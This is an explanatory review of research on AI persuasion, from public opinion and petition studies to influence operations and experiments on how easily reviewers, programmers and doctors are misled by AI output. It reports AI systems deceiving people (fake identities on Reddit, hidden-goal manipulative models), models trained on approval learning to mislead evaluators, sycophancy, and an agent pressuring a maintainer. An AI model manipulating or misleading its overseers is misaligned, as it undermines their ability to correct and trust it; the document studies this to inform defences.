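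Lin and colleagues' chatbot persuaded participants even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it would try to. Distrust of the source may protect people more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. This gives some reason to train reviewers with examples of AI systems misleading people in the reviewers' own field, rather than with a general warning.

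Personal information added less than half a point on average in the levers study, and never more than one. The models received the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An AI system that has worked with an engineer for months could have far more information, including which objections the engineer usually drops. Its messages would also come from a system the engineer already knows. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their participants talked with strangers, and that messages can be unusually effective between people who know each other.

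The experiments reduce the uncertainty about which members of the public AI can persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. But the participants in that study had all volunteered through an online panel, as had those in all seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined. There is much less evidence from outside a few mostly Western countries, and the differences that Akbulut and colleagues found in India are a reason for caution about generalizing.

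The experiments don't settle how far AI can move overseers. The debaters and canvassers in these studies did the persuading, and nobody measured how far an AI model could move them. The closest case among the seven older studies is an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which persuaders argued for right or wrong answers to quiz questions.

### How long the change lasts

Three follow-ups give a rough picture of how the effect of a single conversation fades. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after a month, as Vargiu and Nai report. The longest follow-up is from the 2026 experiments on experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9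 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The fading seems to slow down after the first weeks. If an opinion lost 60% of its shift every month, only 1% of the shift would remain after five months, but the later survey found about 14%. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the experiments used different models and issues and the researchers had not registered the last follow-up in advance. Still, a small part of the change appears to last, which also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

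This leaves much less uncertainty about how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Someone who wants to swing an election would have to talk to voters shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this question for future work. A person can approve a request or make a bank transfer within minutes, while almost all of the initial effect would remain.

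### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 series, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

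Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions. The study included 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

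In the first experiment, the evidence is weakest for the task that took the most work. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to earn more money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

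The petition study also gives reason to doubt that changes in opinion are a good stand-in for changes in action. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The versions that moved opinion most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

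The correlation may be weak partly because the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, which left few real differences for a small experiment to correlate with anything else. Even so, an institute worried about what people do should not use an opinion test to decide which of two models is more dangerous. Such a test could be very precise and still have low accuracy for that decision.

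Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The easiest target for an attacker inside a company might therefore be an engineer who already thinks a safeguard is pointless but has not switched it off, though none of the experiments here tested that.

AI can clearly get people to take small actions. Both teams acknowledge that it is still unknown whether AI can get people to take actions that require sacrifice.

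### Getting people into the conversation

Every effect so far comes from people researchers paid to take part. In the 2026 experiments on experts, participants earned about £12 an hour, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. The payment buys their attention, which is the main limit on what an institute can learn about the public from these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention may matter more than choosing the right technique.

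Payment does not fully explain why participants kept talking. In the levers study, they could stop after two exchanges and keep their fixed fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Many people seem willing to continue once they have started. But these participants had already agreed to spend time on a study, and none of these experiments measured how many people would reply to an AI system that contacted them first.

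## Do these effects appear outside experiments?

People outside a study usually open a chatbot because they want help with something, and they can stop reading when an argument bores them. The eight-week field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to these conditions than the experiments on single conversations. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

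In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Those points count people who give a different answer, so they are not comparable with the average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in controlled conversations.

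### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The researchers can use the group with the ordinary chatbot to separate the effect of the covert arguments from the effects of the news or of using a chatbot at all. The open conversation worked well on the third group, which shows that people from this pool could change their minds about this policy. Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for persuasion studies may not hold their beliefs very strongly. Given the third group's result, weak beliefs cannot explain why the covert chatbot achieved so little.

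The two kinds of persuasion differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the covert chatbot was less persuasive. Participants gave the policy their full attention in the open conversation, but in the covert condition it came up only in passing, perhaps rarely, so they may have seen very little argument despite the eight weeks. The covert chatbot also hid its aim, which may have kept it from arguing forcefully. And the open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

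Two more groups would help to separate these explanations. In one, the chatbot would raise the policy itself and argue at length without admitting its aim. In the other, it would announce its aim but wait for the topic to come up. If the first chatbot persuaded people well and the second did so poorly, attention and dose would be the likely explanation, and a chatbot's need to hide its aim would do little to protect people. This would matter to an institute whose engineers discuss the same software with an AI system every day, since they would get a much larger dose than someone who occasionally mentions tax.

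Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. This is a good reason to worry less about an outside campaigner who wants to reach strangers, but it is less reassuring about a company whose chatbot already has millions of users, or about someone who has tampered with that company's model. Suppose ten million voters use the same chatbot, and it shifts their answers on a referendum question by 1 percentage point (these numbers are invented). That is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote. But an effect this small is hard to distinguish from zero even with 3,160 participants, and the company would have to hide the arguments from everyone who tests its product.

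### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive in practice, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He looked for such effects in the November 2026 US midterms and in foreign influence operations, and found none. He limits the argument to political and social media persuasion.

He cites the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign sent 23,000 texts and that only about 400 people, 1.7% of the voters texted, had a conversation with its chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts.

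Tadepalli writes that the chatbots didn't work, but a reply rate measures only whether people pay attention. CBS News published its article before the election and gave no figures on changed votes. Tadepalli also says the campaign claimed that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for an hour or more. That claim came from a partner at Vector, who has an interest in making the product look good. If it holds for all of the firm's conversations, about 3,500 to 7,000 people spent at least an hour with a campaign chatbot. By comparison, the median conversation in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment lasted about six minutes.

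Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it, so the number of people persuaded is

$$\text{people contacted} \times P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

The controlled experiments measured the last term, and the campaign's reply rate estimates the term before it. If Parsi's chatbot had changed the vote of 5% of the people who talked to it (an invented figure), it would have won 20 votes from 23,000 texts. If it had been four times as persuasive, it would have won 80. Nobody could distinguish either number from zero in an election result, so the result is almost no evidence of how persuasive the chatbot was once a conversation had begun.

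Chatbots may be worth the money for campaigns even when few people reply. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs between $48 and about $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by conventional methods. Scale is a harder problem than cost, because having more conversations requires more people willing to talk. David Rand, who co-authored the election experiments with Lin, also calls getting people to engage a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

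Voters may also resent attempts to persuade them with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge imagined contacts from a campaign they disagreed with. The researchers report that people judged a contact more negatively if it came from an AI chatbot rather than a human, and also if it used persuasion techniques. Because the contacts were imaginary, the experiment measured disapproval, not whether people would have ended a real conversation.

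### What advertising and polls can reveal

Campaigns spent most of their AI money on advertisements. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, mostly by Republicans, yet the Democrats won by a landslide. Tadepalli adds that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have outperformed the polls. Instead, the Washington Post found that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

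This is some evidence that the ads had no large late effect in the Republicans' favour, but it shows little else, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. Polls taken after months of advertising already include any effect the ads had had by then, so only a last-minute effect would appear as a polling error. Polls also go wrong for other reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out, and an error of four points could hide an effect of one or two.

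The ads were also a poor test of the ability the experiments measured. Many altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, such as a Democratic candidate defacing a Bible with a crayon. Unlike a chatbot, they couldn't answer a viewer's objections. An institute would learn something about fake video from their failure, but little about a model that argues with one person for an hour.

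### Influence operations that did spread

For foreign operations, Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which reported no significant increase in audience due to OpenAI's services. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in that report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads.

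His evidence was more than two years old when he published it, and later operations had done better. The ratings below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Those for the two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 come from Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

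| Operation | Rating | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about stolen ChatGPT user data | 1 | One platform, with little or no visible engagement |
| An institute with an index that praises Russia | Low 3 | Several platforms, with few views for most posts |
| Iranian network of fake journalists | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian network with a fake think tank | 5 | Public comments by politicians |

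The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the operation's most successful story spread. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one school's event. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters from entering the country.

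The operators fooled a few people at schools, and news outlets then spread the material to their existing audiences, so the operators did not have to attract a large audience themselves. The Iranian operators similarly used ChatGPT to polish articles and draft emails to editors, whose job includes reading such emails. Their social media comments attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Whether a message reaches a large audience can therefore depend on the judgement of a handful of people, which view counts on social media don't measure.

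How much AI contributed is much less clear. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt* also reports that the operators asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for, and that OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. The Breakout Scale also measures spread rather than changes of mind. The Polish politician, for example, may have held the same view of Bandera's admirers for years.

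The record probably overrepresents clumsy operations, because OpenAI can ban only the operators it notices. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told WXXI News that the Russians' use of AI for shortcuts had helped get them caught. If a group ran an open model on its own computers, OpenAI would have no accounts to examine. In a 2024 interview carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that distribution was the operators' main difficulty, but he warned that operations that had failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them."

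### When people come to the AI

Getting attention is easy when people ask for the argument themselves. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, from users who were not paid to read them.

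We can't assume the same rate for people who haven't asked for a debate, and users may award a delta when they concede only a small point. The count alone also doesn't show how human commenters would have done on the same posts. The researchers also gave the AI several advantages. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a language model chose the best one. Some versions tailored the reply to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the user's past posts.

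*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit's moderators later released. In 43% of them the AI claimed a personal identity, such as being a trauma counsellor, and in 65% it claimed to speak from experience. These tactics are deceptive, but the counts don't show whether the lies won any of the deltas. The Reddit accounts hid that they were machines but argued openly, whereas the covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues hid that it was arguing at all. Hiding that it is a machine evidently does not stop an AI from persuading people who want to hear the other side.

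Many people also go to chatbots for political information, and developers have some control over what they find there. In *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers had people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT named a better match for the user's stated priority in 2 of 576 answers before the midterms and in 34 of 616 (5.5%) about a week afterwards. The share of these answers that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

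The second-round questions asked whom the user should have voted for, so the change of tense may explain part of the difference. But if OpenAI deliberately restrained ChatGPT before the vote, the election was quiet partly because a safeguard worked. An institute that dropped such safeguards because the election was quiet would be removing a possible cause of that quiet. The audit did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote or how often users ask such questions unprompted.

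A chatbot can also distort someone's beliefs by agreeing with them. Jaidka and Ahmed cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models endorse users' actions substantially more often than people do, and that this makes users more certain they are right and less willing to repair a relationship. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could lead them to believe something false or act against their own values than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

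The potential for distortion does not establish that distortion occurred, and a conversation in which a chatbot endorses a false belief may not show where the belief came from. Some people probably already held it. These findings still concern a kind of influence that Velez and colleagues did not test, since their covert chatbot always argued against the person's view. People resist agreement less, and those who enjoy it have a reason to return to the chatbot.

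### From a quiet election to a single engineer

All this evidence is most directly about reach and attention. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can persuade a chosen individual, and the theory of the value of information can show how much weaker. Suppose an institute assigns a probability of 0.6 to AI systems being able to win over large numbers of strangers, and the same probability to an AI system being able to talk a particular engineer into breaking a security rule. The institute then observes an election with no visible AI effect. The table shows how it should revise each probability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

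| Hypothesis | Chance of a quiet election if true | Chance if false | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can win over strangers in large numbers | 40% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| AI can win over a chosen engineer | 95% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If the switching point is 0.45 in both cases, the institute should now spend less on protecting the public from mass persuasion and keep its spending on reviewers the same. The probability for mass persuasion falls a long way because successful mass persuasion would quite often have shown up in the result. The probability for reviewers hardly changes, because a few engineers approving things they shouldn't wouldn't show up in an election or a poll.

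They might leave little trace elsewhere either. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that targets of foreign operations "have an incentive not to publicise such information". An employee who has let an AI system talk them into a mistake has the same incentive, and so does their employer. The public knows about the attempt to shame Scott Shambaugh because he refused to accept the agent's code and then wrote about it. A maintainer who had given in would have had less reason to write about it, and might not have realised anything was wrong.

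A low reply rate also protects a particular person better than it protects a crowd. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a fraudster who needs any 400 victims can write to 23,000 people, but an attacker who needs one specific engineer cannot count on an answer, unless the engineer's job is to read what the AI system writes.

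## How easily are the people who check AI systems misled?

Overseers cannot ignore an AI system's messages as voters can, but they have other advantages over voters. They usually have training in their subject, and their employers pay them to be right. Many also expect mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a survey of software developers in which 46% distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% trusted it. An overseer's question, such as whether a program works, often has a right answer, which is rarely true of a question about tax policy.

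There are also few overseers, and a single wrong approval can do great harm. Suppose an AI system submits 100 flawed changes and reviewers catch 95% of such changes (both numbers are invented). The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the reviewers catch 99%, it is still 63%. This assumes that they learn nothing from the flaws they catch, whereas a real company would probably switch the system off after the first few. An institute therefore needs to know how often reviewers approve bad work and how they react once they notice some, neither of which is measured by the average shift in public opinion.

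One result from research on the public is closer to an overseer's decision, because it counts people who changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders. AI's lead over humans was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But none of these participants were accountable for mistakes, and the policy questions had no correct answer.

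### Manipulation, and work that looks better than it is

An AI system may try to win an overseer's approval, as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently did. An overseer can also approve bad work when the system isn't trying to mislead them. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, and developers often train them on human approval, which also rewards work that only looks right.

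Reviewers can wrongly approve work because they miss an ordinary mistake or because the AI system deliberately misleads them, and the institute has to measure and prevent these two problems differently. Ordinary mistakes turn up throughout a system's work, so a sample of that work gives a fair idea of how many mistakes reviewers miss. A system trying to mislead its reviewers could do honest work almost all the time, so a sample would probably miss the exception. Better software tests help against both problems, while keeping a second reviewer out of contact with the system helps mainly against deliberate influence.

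Most of the experiments on people who judge AI output concern ordinary mistakes. In the others, researchers told a model which answer to argue for.

### Quiz takers with a reason to be right

The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues is the most useful of these for judging deliberate influence. Its latest version is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,242 people online for the main study, and 888 of them each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some of these quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

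For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. For forecasts, whose answers nobody knew yet, they used the recent trend in place of the right answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They could win a bonus for accuracy, and the human persuaders could win one for being persuasive.

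| Condition | Correct answers | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | – |
| AI argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| AI argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

People working alone scored about 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing. When the AI argued for wrong answers, it removed three quarters of that advantage. People who talked with the AI were also more confident overall, at 79 out of 100 compared with 67 for people working alone.

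These figures imply that an AI system can improve a judge's accuracy on average and still mislead them badly when it argues for a wrong answer. If the system argued for the right answer nine times in ten (an invented figure) and people responded as they did in the quiz, their accuracy would be about 80%, nearly ten points better than working alone. But when it argued for the wrong answer, they would do 15 points worse than working alone, and a manager who looked only at the average would miss this. The loss could be larger, since people would probably trust a usually honest system more than one that misled them half the time.

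Quiz takers did become warier. The AI's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. A system that misled its reviewer once a month would give the reviewer far fewer chances to discover this.

The quiz takers also had less incentive to be right than most overseers. The researchers shared 50 bonuses of £10 among roughly 700 people who had a persuader, so each had about a 1 in 14 chance of winning. They banned web searches, whereas a code reviewer can look things up and run the program. On the other hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two years old by late 2026, and newer models may be more persuasive. A follow-up found DeepSeek v3 about as persuasive as the humans in the main study, so the AI's advantage depends on the model.

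### Does training on approval make mistakes harder to see?

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages and ten students who knew Python to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and the students could run the programs.

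The training hardly improved the model's work, but it made the evaluators approve more of its mistakes. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for questions about passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's output as on the original model's, so laziness does not explain the increase.

A later reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in how the researchers had trained the model. It reports that the model received only a shortened passage, which in more than 85% of cases left out information needed to answer the question. The automatic scorer that stood in for human raters during training did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding convincing but could not check whether the answer was true.

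In their reanalysis, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll corrected these faults in one of the three training setups and also switched to a newer model. Training then raised the share of right answers from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so the study's finding that attentive people with a few minutes per item approved many more of the trained model's mistakes still stands. The study is therefore still evidence about efficacy, but it is now weak evidence about propensity, because it is much less clear how often ordinary training produces a model like that.

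### Checking a system that is usually right

Most raters work with a system that is right much more often than wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

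GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After up to 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without checking it. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers offered the last 39 participants $15 for each correct answer, and this group did about as well as the rest. The comparison is rough because the instructions changed too, but it gives no sign that the bonus improved accuracy.

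In another study of 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These people did better on questions the AI got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. An institute that worries about rare but serious mistakes might want to include this step even if it doesn't change overall accuracy.

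### Programmers and doctors

The freelancers mostly lacked specialist knowledge of what they were checking. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who knew the subject, at least in general. Each participant looked at short Python programs, each with an AI-written check, a line of code meant to confirm that the program's result is correct. Half of the checks were wrong.

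The programmers correctly judged 74% of the good checks but only 49% of the bad ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so a manager could not have used it to decide which approvals to recheck. Written explanations of the checks didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did.

Suppose a company's AI system writes 100 checks, ten of them wrong (both numbers are invented), and its reviewers perform like these programmers. They would approve about 67 of the 90 good checks and five of the ten bad ones. The share of bad checks would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the company would have rejected 23 good checks. Reviewers who know their own codebase may do better. But the checks in the experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to see.

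Doctors are a useful comparison because they have years of training and are used to taking responsibility for their decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. Since the advice on the other three cases was sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

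Experience seems to reduce the effect but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An institute would gain something by assigning its most senior people to the riskiest approvals, but on these figures they would still be wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

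Results from real clinics look better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of doctors who had received an AI-written assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not. The researchers found no systematic difference, which suggests the doctors did not simply copy the AI. However, the comparison pools all the AI's assessments, so it provides little evidence of how the doctors would respond to a wrong one.

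### Does it help to hear both sides?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human or a weaker AI model judges between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which researchers assign to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A reviewer who reads only an AI system's own account of its work is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

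Two recent studies with human judges favour debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. In both studies, the researchers recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's arguments.

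| Subject | What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the technology experiment probably overstates the benefit of debate. The people who saw a debate happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of their improvement may be regression to the mean. They finished only about eight points above guessing. In the COVID-19 experiment, the two groups started close together, and the judges who saw a debate finished ten points ahead.

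Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. Combining people's separate votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to have reviewers record their decisions before they talk.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than it was among the programmers. People who had seen a debate were right in 61% of their judgements overall, and in 75% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An institute could accept these confident judgements and check the rest further, but they made up only 28% of the total.

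Earlier results were mixed. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which short debates did not help judges, and others in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They also cite work in which debaters trained to win over a weaker AI judge learned both to argue better and to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The debaters in both experiments in the table had no such training, so those results may not hold for systems trained to win over the people who judge them.

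### What nobody has measured

No large study appears to have tested professional overseers of AI, such as safety evaluators or the engineers who approve an AI agent's changes at a software company. There isn't even a basic description of how they work. The first question in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a research plan published before the study itself, is how professionals approach the task.

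Participants in the existing studies also spent too little time with the AI, in most cases less than two hours, to show whether long use makes people easier or harder to mislead. After a year of good work from the same system, an engineer might know its weak points, or might have stopped looking for them. The quiz takers became warier, but their AI misled them half the time.

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three or ten minutes and did not test whether more time would help. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* notes that developers tend to avoid close reading when their priority is finishing the task, which suggests that deadlines make reviewers easier to mislead. But the freelancers had 20 minutes per question, and their results show that extra time may not help people who lack the knowledge to use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review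 of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree more often with wrong output. If so, reviewers will become easier to mislead as AI systems take on harder work, even if the systems never try to mislead them.

Companies often rely on a second reviewer, but how much that helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same flaws. If each misses half of the flawed changes (an invented figure), a quarter get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but half do when they miss the same ones, and the second reviewer then adds nothing. The combined votes in Carro and colleagues' study suggest that people's mistakes differ enough for a second opinion to help, but the voters were members of the public who had just read a debate.

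Automated aids have a poor record so far. Recchia and colleagues gave some of their freelancers a list of AI-written questions to research, but they did no better than the others. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but, in most settings, did not help weaker AI models acting as judges. None of these studies tested the aids that code reviewers use most, such as automatic test suites.

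Of the missing figures, the most important for the defence budget is how much deliberate influence adds to ordinary mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's reviewers approve 40% of flawed changes when the AI system isn't trying to influence them. If they approve 45% when it is, the company should spend its money on better review in general, and another persuasion test would add little. If they approve 80%, the company should limit what the system can say to reviewers and add a second approver who never hears from it. The nearest thing to an estimate is the increase in wrong answers among the quiz takers, from about 30% when they worked alone to 45% when the AI argued for the wrong answer.

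## Can automated tests replace human participants?

To learn how many extra mistakes reviewers make under deliberate influence, an institute would have to recruit reviewers and let an AI system try to mislead them. Such experiments are slow, and some would be unethical, such as trying to talk volunteers into terrorism. Developers and researchers therefore also use tests without human participants, in which they count the manipulative tactics in a model's messages, check whether the model agrees to persuade people towards harm, or have it try to persuade other language models that play the part of people.

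Counting a model's manipulative tactics and checking whether it refuses to manipulate both measure propensity, which is how readily the model tries to manipulate people. These tests can inform a decision about efficacy, which is how well the manipulation works, only if propensity and efficacy are correlated. Tests on simulated people estimate efficacy directly, but only if the simulated people change their minds as real people do.

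### Three times the tactics, about the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy in the same conversations, so their study is the best check on whether one predicts the other. They ran nine experiments on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The rest read the slanted information cards.

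The policy experiments included the petition and the donation. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched, and how many people committed money.

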